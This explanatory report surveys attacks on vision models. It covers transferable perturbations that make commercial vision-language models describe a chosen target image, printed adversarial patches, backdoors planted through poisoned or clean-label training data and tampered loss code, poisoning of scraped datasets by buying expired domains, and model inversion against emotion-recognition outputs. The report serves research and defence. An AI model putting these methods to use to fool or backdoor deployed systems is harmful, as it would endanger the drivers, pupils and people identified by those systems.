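| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither training data nor architecture | 55 | 18% |

The best-informed attacker made the model less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten equally common classes. The least-informed attacker did nearly as well. Of the 73% of pictures that the model had classified correctly before the attacks, the attacker with full knowledge made it misclassify 89%, and the attacker with no knowledge 75%. When the researchers also blurred the pictures used to train the least-informed attacker's substitute model, to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

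Zhang and colleagues warn against applying these figures to other systems. They chose a simple model because they had to train many versions of it, and publicly available CIFAR-10 models are much more accurate. They also suspect that CIFAR-10's uniformity made it easy for the attacker to train a substitute resembling the target. The two architectures may also have differed only slightly. The report gives the target 64 hidden layers and the substitute 32, but a note describes the target as a three-layer network. In addition, every attacker in the experiment could alter each pixel digitally. The researchers recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on the models it uses.

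Secrecy helped more in tests by Mądry and colleagues on a network trained to resist attacks. The network was 64.2% accurate on pictures made with seven attack steps against a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% when the seven steps were run against the network itself. Pictures made with a copy that had only ordinary training barely affected it, leaving accuracy at about 86%.

### Transfer to vision-language models

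Recent work has moved from small classifiers to general vision-language models, which have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker needs a different loss. Zhao and colleagues altered one picture until several open vision encoders converted it and a chosen target picture into similar lists of numbers. If a commercial model's encoder works similarly, the model will describe the target picture when given the altered one.

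Earlier versions of this method matched small crops of the pictures one at a time. Zhao and colleagues found that this wasted much of the effort. The encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of tiles, and moving a crop slightly changes the contents of every tile. Two crops that overlapped heavily could therefore give gradients with almost nothing in common. Averaging the gradients over several crops keeps what they share and cancels much of the rest. If the differences were uncorrelated, averaging ten crops would cut their variance to a tenth.

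The table shows how often Zhao and colleagues succeeded at three limits. They used 100 pairs of pictures and had no access to the internals of the commercial models.

| Largest change per value (of 255) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
| 8 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| 16 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

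In the main comparison, also at a limit of 16, the method succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. These rates differ from those in the table, which shows that they can vary considerably between runs. In a test with 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53% for Astra and 61% for Luna.

The standard for success here is looser than getting a road sign mislabelled. A language model compared the descriptions of the altered and target pictures, and a similarity score of 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. On GPT-6 Astra, only 20% of the descriptions of altered pictures contained all the keywords that people had chosen for the target picture. An attacker can often make a description resemble the target's, but is less likely to control every detail.

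In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) chose where to alter a picture by covering parts of it and recording how an open model's descriptions changed. They then concentrated their changes on the parts that mattered most. Without querying the commercial models in advance, they succeeded in 93% of attempts on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Probing the target model itself took 121 queries per picture and raised the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. People who checked 300 of the automatic verdicts agreed with 93.7% of them, which is some reassurance about the loose measure.

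Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. OpenAI's newer models were more resistant in two studies. Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded every time on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, but far less often on the GPT-6 models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which attacked with altered pairs of pictures and text, found the GPT-5 series more resistant than GPT-4.1. Anthropic's models show the opposite trend. An older method, M-Attack, succeeded on only 9% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, but on 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The two set-ups differed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

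Longer reasoning does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while working out an answer, gave the description the attacker wanted in 98% of the tests by Zhao and colleagues. In some cases it flagged a suspicious area, inspected it and still described the target picture.

Saving the altered picture as a compressed JPEG gave little protection, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o, an older model. Passing the picture through an image generator to remove the changes cut the success rate to 7% at the strongest setting, but this comes close to redrawing the picture.

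These attacks are a practical concern for any service that accepts pictures from strangers, since an attacker can alter the file before uploading it. They do not show that someone could get the same effect by changing an object in front of a camera.

### Adversarial patches

An attacker who cannot alter the image file has to alter the scene. One way is to place an adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern, on or near an object. The patch is limited in area rather than in how much it can change each pixel, and it usually looks conspicuous.

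Zhang and colleagues trace adversarial patches to Brown and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that a large enough sticker with a colourful pattern could fool a classifier. Other researchers soon extended the idea to object detectors. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker can build the loss from the confidence scores of the proposed boxes and lower those scores until the detector drops the boxes.

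A pattern calculated for one photograph tends to fail in the next, because the camera has moved or the sun has gone in. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

*p*\* = the pattern *p* that maximises the average of *L*(*θ*, *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*), *y*) over *x* and *t*

Here *x* is a scene, *t* is a set of viewing conditions, and *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*) is the picture that results when the computer puts the pattern into the scene under those conditions. The other symbols have the same meaning as before. The optimisation repeats the following steps:

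1. The computer draws some scenes at random, along with an angle, a distance and a level of light for each.
2. It turns, shrinks and brightens or darkens the pattern to match, and pastes it into each scene.
3. It runs the pictures through the model and works back from the loss to the pixels of the pattern.
4. It averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern, keeping the colours within the range that a printer can produce.

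In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used this approach to make a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern caused a classifier to label it a rifle.

A pattern optimized for its average effect across many angles cannot do better at any one angle than a pattern designed for that angle alone, and it usually does worse. The attacker can average over a narrower range of conditions, but the attack may then fail if the camera operates outside that range.

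Printing adds errors that the simulation may not include. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, ink spreads, and the camera alters the colours again. Shadows, glare and dirt on the surface change them further. These changes can defeat an attack that depends on exact differences between neighbouring pixels.

Distance is often a bigger obstacle. A patch that covers 100 by 100 pixels at 10 metres covers only about 10 by 10 at 100 metres with the same camera. The attacker then controls 100 pixels instead of 10,000, and each one blends the colours of a larger part of the pattern, so fine detail disappears. In Zhang and colleagues' drone tests, the patches stopped interfering with the detectors once the camera was too high to resolve the pattern.

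The viewing angle has a similar effect. From 60 degrees to one side, a flat patch appears half as wide as from the front, and other objects may cover part of it. On a moving target, the distance and angle change from one video frame to the next, so the patch has to work throughout the sequence.

These limits do not affect every attacker equally. Someone who attacks a road sign knows roughly where the cars will be and which way their cameras will point, and can optimise for those views. Hiding a vehicle from aircraft is harder because the attacker doesn't control the camera's height or direction. If the attacker doesn't have the model, the patch must also transfer, meaning that it has to work on a model it wasn't optimised for as well as under physical conditions.

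Published successes can therefore make attacks seem more reliable than they are. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but failed to reproduce others, and came to believe that some published results were "likely cherry-picked examples". A photograph of a patch fooling a camera shows that the patch worked at least once, from that position and in that light. Judging the risk requires the success rate across the distances, angles and weather in which the system operates.

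## Tampering with training: poisoned data and backdoors

Someone who wants a car to misread stop signs can tamper with the training photographs while the carmaker is still collecting them, years before the car reaches the road. This is called poisoning, and unlike evasion, it requires a way to influence the training process.

The crudest method is to swap labels. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) describes training a detector after marking some real faces as fake and some fake ones as real. Widespread false labels usually make a model less accurate overall, which its owner is likely to notice.

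A backdoor is more selective because it stays hidden until a chosen trigger, such as a yellow sticker, is in the picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that a backdoor requires more access than an adversarial patch, which works on an unmodified model. With that access, the attacker can train the model to respond to many everyday objects and doesn't need to calculate a pattern. The trigger can even be something the attacker doesn't have to place in the scene, such as a car in a rare colour.

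### How a few images teach a second rule

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to the collection and labels them "45 mph". Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training then minimises as a sum:

total loss = loss on the clean images + loss on the poisoned images

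With the earlier raw scores of 4 for stop, 2 for the speed limit and 1 for yield, the false label gives a loss of 2.17. Training could reduce this by lowering the stop score for every stop sign, but that would raise the loss on the clean photographs, which are far more common. A weight that responds only to the sticker reduces the loss without affecting the clean photographs. If it adds 6 to the speed limit score whenever the sticker is present, the scores become 4, 8 and 1, the speed limit's share rises from 11.4% to 98.1% and the loss falls to 0.02. On a sign without a sticker, the weight multiplies zero, so the scores don't change.

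A real network spreads the new rule over many weights, but the result is similar. The model still classifies ordinary signs correctly, so a test on clean photographs does not reveal the backdoor. A test on photographs from the poisoned collection does not reveal it either, because that collection contains the false labels and the test counts the attacker's answer as correct. According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), backdoors are hard to detect from accuracy alone because the model has low error on both the corrupted training data and clean new data.

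Researchers therefore report two measures, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define as probabilities. In a test they become simple shares:

- Clean accuracy is the share of clean test images that the model labels correctly.
- The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

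Suppose an unpoisoned model that reads road signs gets 980 of 1,000 clean photographs right and a poisoned one gets 972. The drop in clean accuracy, from 98% to 97.2%, could easily be chance variation between two rounds of training. A tester who knows the trigger then puts the sticker on 200 stop and yield signs. The poisoned model reads 190 of them as speed limits, so the attack success rate is 95%. The tester has to leave real speed limit signs out of this second test. If 50 were added, even the unpoisoned model would score about 20%, because reading them correctly would count as a successful attack.

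The developer does not know the trigger, so they can measure only accuracy on clean images. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), 500 poisoned images were enough for an average attack success rate of 99.19%, with accuracy on clean images at 98.34%.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

Early experiments mostly pasted the trigger into the image file. Wenger and colleagues tested whether wearable objects would also work as triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven such objects, and collected 535 clean and 2,670 triggered pictures. They then retrained the last layers of three existing face recognition networks to identify the volunteers. A quarter of the training images showed people wearing the trigger and were labelled with one volunteer's name.

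| Trigger | Attack success rate, three networks | Clean accuracy, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Bandana | 98–99% | 94–100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 96–100% | 90–98% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 81–98% | 94–98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 58–85% | 63–92% |

Networks without a backdoor gave the attacker's label about 10% of the time, as expected when one volunteer in ten is the target. Their clean accuracy was 99–100%, but two of the three networks backdoored with the dot stickers reached only 90%. A developer who expected 99% might well investigate.

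The earrings failed because the networks relied on the middle of the face and mostly ignored its edges, where earrings are worn. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the centre of the face, the success rate on one network rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck cut their success rate from 99% to 81%.

Even an attacker who could supply pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the collection succeeded every time with sunglasses as the trigger and 68% of the time with white tape. The attacker also did not need photographs of people wearing the trigger, because networks trained on faces with sunglasses pasted in later responded to people wearing real ones.

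Similar objects can set off a physical trigger's backdoor by accident, a problem that digital triggers largely avoid. More than half of 26 common accessories, including hats and headbands, activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor had a lower average activation rate, 20%, but only because three volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs. Without those three in the training data, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses that the researchers tried activated it every time. Accidental activations would soon expose a backdoor like that if the camera were at a busy entrance. The attacker can make them less frequent by adding correctly labelled pictures of similar objects to the training data.

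In a smaller test, Wenger and colleagues put a smiley sticker on nine kinds of object, such as mugs, laptops and tennis balls. Once a tenth of the training images were poisoned, accuracy on clean images and the attack's success rate were both around 90% or higher.

These experiments show that a real object in an ordinary photograph can trigger a backdoor. They are weaker evidence about commercial systems, because the face networks had to distinguish only ten people in the main test and the attacker needed to poison 15–25% of the training data, more than most outsiders could add to a company's collection. The networks were also trained to identify people, so the results may not carry over to recognizing emotions.

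### Poisoned images with correct labels

Anyone checking the photographs by hand would notice a stop sign labelled "45 mph". *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) names this as the main drawback of false labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids it by keeping every label true. The attacker might put the sticker only on real speed limit signs and alter those photographs slightly to make the sign itself harder for the network to recognise. The network then learns to rely on the sticker because it is easier to recognise.

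Feature collision, another clean-label method, targets one picture, such as a photograph of a stop sign. The attacker alters a photograph of a speed limit sign until the network's internal description of it resembles that of the stop sign. People still see a speed limit sign in the altered photograph, but a network trained on it is likely to classify the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Both methods require more computation than using false labels, and Abbasi and colleagues note that they often require more knowledge of the model. They can also fail. *MakeupAttack* (2024) found two established clean-label attacks ineffective against face recognition models.

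A related attack targets face spoofing detectors, which are meant to catch someone holding a printed or on-screen photograph up to a camera to pass as another person. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, embedded the facial features from one such photograph in pictures of live people. The altered pictures looked almost unchanged and were still correctly labelled "live". A detector trained on them could learn to accept that photograph as a live person.

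In one test, the researchers replaced half the live pictures, and the detector then accepted the chosen fake every time. Its overall error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which an attentive owner could notice, although the researchers describe the rate as almost unchanged. Another detector accepted the fake every time when they replaced 60% of the live pictures, and its error rate fell slightly, from 2.6% to 2.0%. On a second dataset, the highest success rate they list was 43%, with 80% of the pictures replaced. An attacker who can swap half of a company's live pictures already controls much of its training, and each backdoor admits only the fake chosen in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that poisoned pictures can pass inspection than that an outsider could get past a phone's face check.

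### Removing a trigger without removing the backdoor

An owner who discovers the yellow sticker can retrain the model on correctly labelled stop signs that carry it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker may still be able to activate the backdoor by other means.

Just before its last layer, a network computes a list of numbers that describes the picture. The researchers averaged these lists for clean pictures and for pictures with the trigger. The difference between the two averages gives the direction in which the trigger shifts the list. When they shifted the lists for 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures in that direction, without changing the pictures, the average probability of the attacker's label rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

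If the backdoor is a direction, other changes to a picture might produce the same shift. Abad and colleagues searched for such changes, which they call alternative triggers, using a version of projected gradient descent that rewards both the attacker's label and movement in that direction. The table shows how often the original and alternative triggers worked on CIFAR-10 after BAN and NAD, two methods of repairing a model by further training. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so chance level is about 10%.

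| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small white square | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Pattern that differs for each picture | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Nearly all of these models would have passed as repaired if tested only with the original trigger. It is less clear how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor, because ordinary networks are also easy to fool with calculated changes, and Abad and colleagues do not report running the same search on models that never had a backdoor. An ordinary targeted attack, which does not use the backdoor direction, succeeded 98% of the time on the unrepaired model whose trigger was the white square. The alternative triggers are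 also less practical than a sticker, because the attacker needs access to the model's internals to calculate a new one for each picture.

The finding fits the results of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure the model is clean. They also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model picks up from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. An owner who finds suspicious behaviour therefore cannot always tell whether anyone planted it, and attackers may be able to exploit natural trojans too.

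### How a poisoned model could reach its users

Few organisations collect all their own data and train a model from scratch, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet the public datasets and ready-made models it uses. Attackers can also tamper with the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered only the part that computes the loss, so that it created poisoned examples while the model trained. The attacker did not need to see the data or the finished model. They used this method to plant backdoors in object classifiers and to make a model that counts faces in a photograph secretly identify particular people. Someone who read the code could find the change, but the automatic tests in popular training libraries checked little more than the format of the output.

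**Scraped face images.** Makers of large image collections often publish a list of web links and leave users to download the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain and put a different picture behind the old link. In PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, three collections of celebrity faces, between 3.7% and 6.5% of the pictures were on expired domains. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.17% of VGG Face, or about 4,400 pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a general collection of some 400 million captioned images.

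Poisoning such small shares of the training data can be enough for an attack with a narrow aim. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. That attack targeted a single image, whereas Wenger and colleagues wanted a trigger that worked on anyone who wore it.

The researchers did not poison any public data. They found no evidence that anyone else had, but they checked only LAION-400M and another general collection, not the face datasets. The face datasets are used to train face recognition, not FER. The demonstration closest to FER is *FaceHack* (2020), which used natural facial expressions as triggers to make a face recognition model misidentify people. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a model that outputs an emotion. FER developers who start from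 a network trained on scraped faces could still inherit a backdoor from it.

Companies that need an object detector often download one and retrain it on their own pictures, but retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers put a backdoor in a general image encoder, and classifiers that other people built on it inherited the backdoor.

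Researchers have also extended backdoor attacks from models that assign single labels to models that label every pixel of a street scene. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes attacks on such models in driving, including by an attacker who can poison part of the data but has no access to the model. The attacker might aim to make pedestrians or vehicles disappear from the output when a trigger, such as a printed sticker, is present. These attacks are harder to carry out on real roads than in digital tests. According to *FIGhost* (2025), a study of backdoors in traffic sign recognition, attacks with digital triggers often fail outdoors, and a physical trigger affects every passing vehicle until someone returns to remove it. All of these attacks are research demonstrations, and no real backdoor in a vehicle's vision system appears to have been publicly reported.

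**Open satellite data and foundation models.** Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, warn that the cost of collecting satellite data and training on it pushes users towards other people's datasets and weights. They poisoned 30% of the training images in two public land-use collections by blending in a very blurred second picture as a hard-to-see trigger. On one common network, accuracy on clean images fell from 95.7% to 93.8% in the first collection and from 94.7% to 93.6% in the second. The network mislabelled images containing the trigger 89% of the time in the first collection and 98% in the second. The attack was untargeted, so these rates do not show that an attacker could choose the wrong label, for example by making the network label an airfield as farmland.

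The blurred picture covers the whole image, so an attacker would have to add it to the file after the satellite had taken the photograph. The first backdoor study on satellite images, which *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) also reviews, used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels. In one of Dräger and colleagues' collections, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the square would be 7.5 metres across on the ground, about the size of a large tarpaulin. It produced a wrong label only 45% of the time on the same network in that collection. The researchers inserted the square digitally, so nobody has shown that a real tarpaulin would work.

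A foundation model for Earth observation is a large network trained on many satellite images, which others then adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or finding ships. A backdoor in one could spread to every model adapted from it. This is plausible because models built on general image encoders have inherited backdoors from them, but that evidence does not come from satellite models. No real case is publicly known, though a government that found one might keep it secret.

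### Why an insider might bother

An employee who can edit the training data may also be able to delete it, steal it or disable the product, which supports Raff and colleagues' doubts about poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that poisoning is not feasible when an organisation trusts its data, produces the data itself or makes it hard to alter, for example by using secure cameras. The attack also works only if the developer uses the poisoned images and the attacker then gets the trigger in front of the right camera.

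The objection is strongest for an employee who wants quick, visible damage and weaker for one who wants to stay hidden. Deleted files cast suspicion on whoever had access that day, while a backdoor can go unused until long after the person who planted it has left. Many people who handle training data also have no access to anything else. A labeller cannot switch off a customer's security cameras, but *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) argues that an insider could easily add a few poisoned pictures, or a few tens, to the training data of a system that checks staff badges by face. The data labellers in Grosse and colleagues' survey who sabotaged their work had this kind of limited access, although nobody reported a backdoor there.

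Some poisoners would work from outside the organisation they affect, for example by buying an expired web address, uploading a free detector or volunteering code to a public library. This may be the main attraction for a foreign intelligence service, because a poisoned model can end up on a closed network that the service's agents could never enter. Such a service also has the resources to poison many datasets and wait to see which ones its target uses.

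## Facial expression recognition: the stakes for users

The people in front of the camera usually gain or lose the most from the output of a facial expression recognition (FER) model. An error can lead to a clumsy response or an unfair score, and a leak can expose a face they thought was private. An intelligence service with the resources and patience to poison a dataset probably has no interest in everyday expressions, such as a shop assistant's smile.

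### What products do with the label

Employers use the most disputed products. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* describes software said to infer how employees feel from signals such as facial expressions and voices. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes school systems that may estimate how engaged pupils are, for use in grading them or assessing their teacher. *Lie to Me* (Baia, Biondi and colleagues, 2022) cites medical systems that look for patients who need immediate help, and shops that track customers' reactions to products.

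Video interview software can score applicants' expressions, although HireVue, a large American supplier, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. The review *Smart Driver Monitoring Robotic System to Enhance Road Safety* (2024) describes a system that uses a camera to monitor the driver's face and emotional state. Companion robots use people's expressions to choose replies, and when SoftBank introduced its Pepper robot in 2014, it said the robot could read emotions.

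| Use | What the product does with the label | What a wrong label can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace monitoring | Adds it to a mood or performance score that a manager sees | An unfair review |
| Hiring | Scores or ranks applicants | A job |
| Education | Estimates engagement and adjusts the lesson | The wrong exercise or an unfair mark |
| Cars | Suggests a break or changes the music | A needless suggestion, or a missing one |
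| Companion products | Chooses what to say and in what tone | A cheerful reply to someone in distress |

### A misread face in a lesson

A school might run a tutoring program on its laptops that takes a webcam frame every ten seconds, crops the face and passes it to an FER model. If a pupil frowns when she concentrates, the model might score anger at 46%, neutral at 38% and the other labels at 16% combined. The program would then label her as frustrated, replace the problem she was about to solve with an easier one and add an encouraging message.

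After this happens a few times, she stops trusting the program and turns her face away from the camera, which the program records as inattention. A 40-minute lesson produces 240 frames. If the program marks her as disengaged in 72 of them, her engagement score is 70%. A classmate who pays just as much attention with a blank face is marked disengaged in only 12 and scores 95%. Averaging over many frames removes random errors, but it doesn't correct her score, because the program makes the same mistake each time she frowns.

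The errors in this example involve no attack, and such errors are common. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for seven labels. The best conventional classifier was right on 92.2% of pictures in RAF-DB, a collection of about 30,000 faces, but on only 67.5% in AffectNet. When Dong and colleagues trained three leading classifiers on RAF-DB and tested them on a different collection, accuracy was between 63.5% and 72.7%. A school that bought the program because of the 92% figure might find it less accurate on its own students.

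A deliberate attack would do the same sort of harm as these errors. A classmate who tampered with the girl's webcam feed could lower her score further, and she would struggle to prove it, because a sudden run of wrong labels looks much like the model's normal behaviour. A pupil could raise their own score more easily, by smiling at the camera.

### What counts as a correct label

The accuracy figures above measure agreement with human annotators. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also show anger in many other ways, which vary with culture and situation, and a scowl often expresses something else, such as concentration.

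Suppose, using invented figures, that office workers are angry 5% of the time, scowl in 30% of their angry moments, and scowl in 5% of all other moments. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry and produce 15 scowls, while the other 950 produce about 48. Only 15 of the 63 scowls, or 24%, come from an angry person. A model that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong in about three of every four reports.

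Psychologists in Ekman's tradition reply that people in many cultures match posed faces to the same emotion words well above chance. Barrett and colleagues object that these experiments often give participants a short list of words to choose from, and that posed faces are a poor guide to what people do when they feel an emotion. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its public face analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

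Whether an output is correct therefore depends on what the product is supposed to detect. A camera app that waits for everyone to smile only needs to detect the displayed expression, which annotators can judge from a photograph. They cannot confirm from a photograph that an employee feels angry, which is what a manager's dashboard reports. Attack studies also rely on annotators' labels. A 90% success rate is good evidence that outsiders can control the output, but the model may already have been wrong about how those people felt before the attack. If someone is hiding their sadness, an attack that changes the output from "neutral" to "sad" brings it closer to what they feel.

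### Attacks that change the label

Baia and colleagues wanted to stop software from detecting emotions in people's photographs. They replaced the last layers of MobileNetV2, a small network trained to recognise everyday objects, and retrained it on AffectNet with eight labels. They chose 80 pictures that the network labelled correctly, ten for each label, and looked for combinations of Instagram-style filters that would change the predicted label.

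Their search imitates evolution:

1. The computer makes up ten random sequences of filters for a picture.
2. It adjusts the intensity and strength of each filter over several trials.
3. It scores each sequence by whether the label changed and by how closely the result resembles the original picture.
4. It keeps the best sequences, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process for ten rounds.

The search uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Sequences of three filters changed the label on 73 of the 80 pictures (91.25%), sequences of four on 75, and sequences of five on 77. The label changed on every picture originally labelled with something other than fear or happiness. The attack was untargeted, but some errors had a clear direction. For example, the model labelled more than half of the neutral faces as sad and more than half of the contemptuous faces as happy.

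The result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Judging by the settings, the attack needs roughly 1,500 queries per picture, which an employee could not send to an employer's system unnoticed. The researchers also attacked only the one small network. They do not report how often randomly chosen filters would have changed the label, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. They describe the altered pictures as natural-looking, but report that most similarity scores were below 0.3, on a measure that gives identical pictures a score of 1. They may have plotted difference instead of similarity, but if not, the filters changed the photographs a great deal.

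Dong and colleagues tested stronger classifiers on the 3,068 test pictures in the basic part of RAF-DB, using three attacks from a standard software library. Square changes blocks of the picture and keeps the changes that help the attack, here with a limit of 50 queries. Pixle moves existing pixels around. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically and requires access to the model's weights. The table gives accuracy for three conventional classifiers and for their own model, EmoDC.

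| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Square | Pixle | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0% | 69.6% | 38.6% | 16.5% |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 33.8% |
| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 71.1% | 72.5% | 26.1% |
| EmoDC | 89.2% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 72.3% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the squares of all APGD's changes to a picture could add up to at most 0.5². Spread evenly over the 196,608 values in a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, that would change each value by 0.5 / √196,608, or about 0.001, which is roughly 0.3 of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Random noise had to be over a hundred times as strong to do comparable damage. With a typical change of 50 steps per value, it cut POSTER++ to 35.7%.

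EmoDC resists attack better than POSTER++ because it classifies expressions with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to the picture of a face, then predicts that noise once for each of several descriptions, such as a happy or a disgusted expression. The description that gives the smallest prediction error becomes the label. Under the APGD attack, EmoDC lost 19% of its correct answers, compared with 72% for POSTER++. But EmoDC is about three percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures and takes 29.5 milliseconds per picture instead of 5.2.

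EmoDC's advantage may shrink under an attack designed specifically for it, which Dong and colleagues did not create. As Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) recall in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, earlier defences often looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. Georgiou and colleagues still list resistance to adversarial changes and deepfakes as a goal for future FER systems.

All of these experiments altered image files. Physical tests of attacks on FER are scarce, and nobody appears to have published success rates for a worn or printed pattern across different angles and lighting. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) covers eyeglass frames, hats, stickers and make-up, but only as attacks on face recognition. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) also tested attacks on face recognition.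 Five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses in several poses and kinds of lighting, and the glasses worked better than an earlier method.

In *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (January 2026), Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin discuss attacks on emotion recognition at length and describe an "emotion poisoning" stage, in which a patch changes the emotion that a system reports. However, they calculated the patches against an identity classifier, and their planned evaluations cover identity, patch quality and transfer, with no separate test of emotion labels. The success rates of 60% to 80% in their charts are therefore not evidence about facial expression recognition. They also pasted the patches into image files.

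A worn pattern may also work less well against FER, because an expression is a movement. A pattern on the cheek stretches when the wearer smiles, and it must keep working from frame to frame to fool a product that averages over a whole lesson. An attacker also has the simpler option of faking a smile, which almost anyone can do. Face recognition does not offer a similar option, because nobody can easily take on another person's bone structure.

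### Rebuilding a face from its emotion scores

In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct a picture from the model's output. This could put children at risk even if their school deletes its webcam pictures and keeps only the emotion scores, believing that six or seven numbers cannot identify a child. In their 2021 study, Zhao and Zhang's group assumed that the attacker had obtained stored outputs, for instance through a data breach, and could send pictures to the model but not see its weights.

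The attacker first collects other face pictures, runs them through the FER model and records the scores. A second network then learns to turn scores back into faces. Training minimises

*L* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> (*I*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*)²

where *x* is a picture, *F*(*x*) is the FER model's output and *I* is the inversion network. The loss is small when the reconstructed pixels are close to the original ones. Once trained, the network can work on stolen outputs whose pictures the attacker has never seen.

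Emotion scores alone gave poor reconstructions that looked much the same for different people, since thousands of people can produce the same six numbers. The reconstructions improved sharply when the model also supplied explanations in the form of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the face that most influenced its answer. A map contains hundreds or thousands of numbers arranged in the shape of the face, so it can reveal where the eyes and mouth are and sometimes what they look like.

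To measure the leak, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the people in the collection and counted how often it identified them from the reconstructions. Explanations raised this rate by a factor of up to 33, or up to 42 when the model supplied several maps for each answer. Maps made by multiplying the gradient by the original pixels leaked the most. Even if the model gave no explanations, the attacker could train a substitute model that did and learn to guess the missing maps, which raised the rate by a factor of up to 2.15.

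These factors do not measure how many people an attacker could identify. The collection contained 115 people, so random guessing would be right about 0.9% of the time. If reconstructions from scores alone did no better, 33 times that rate would be about 29%. The conditions also favoured the attacker. The photographs were taken in a laboratory, the FER model was small, and the researchers describe dividing the collection between the owner and the attacker by picture rather than by person, so the attacker may have trained on other pictures of the same faces. Explanations also helped attacks trained on a different kind of face picture, but less.

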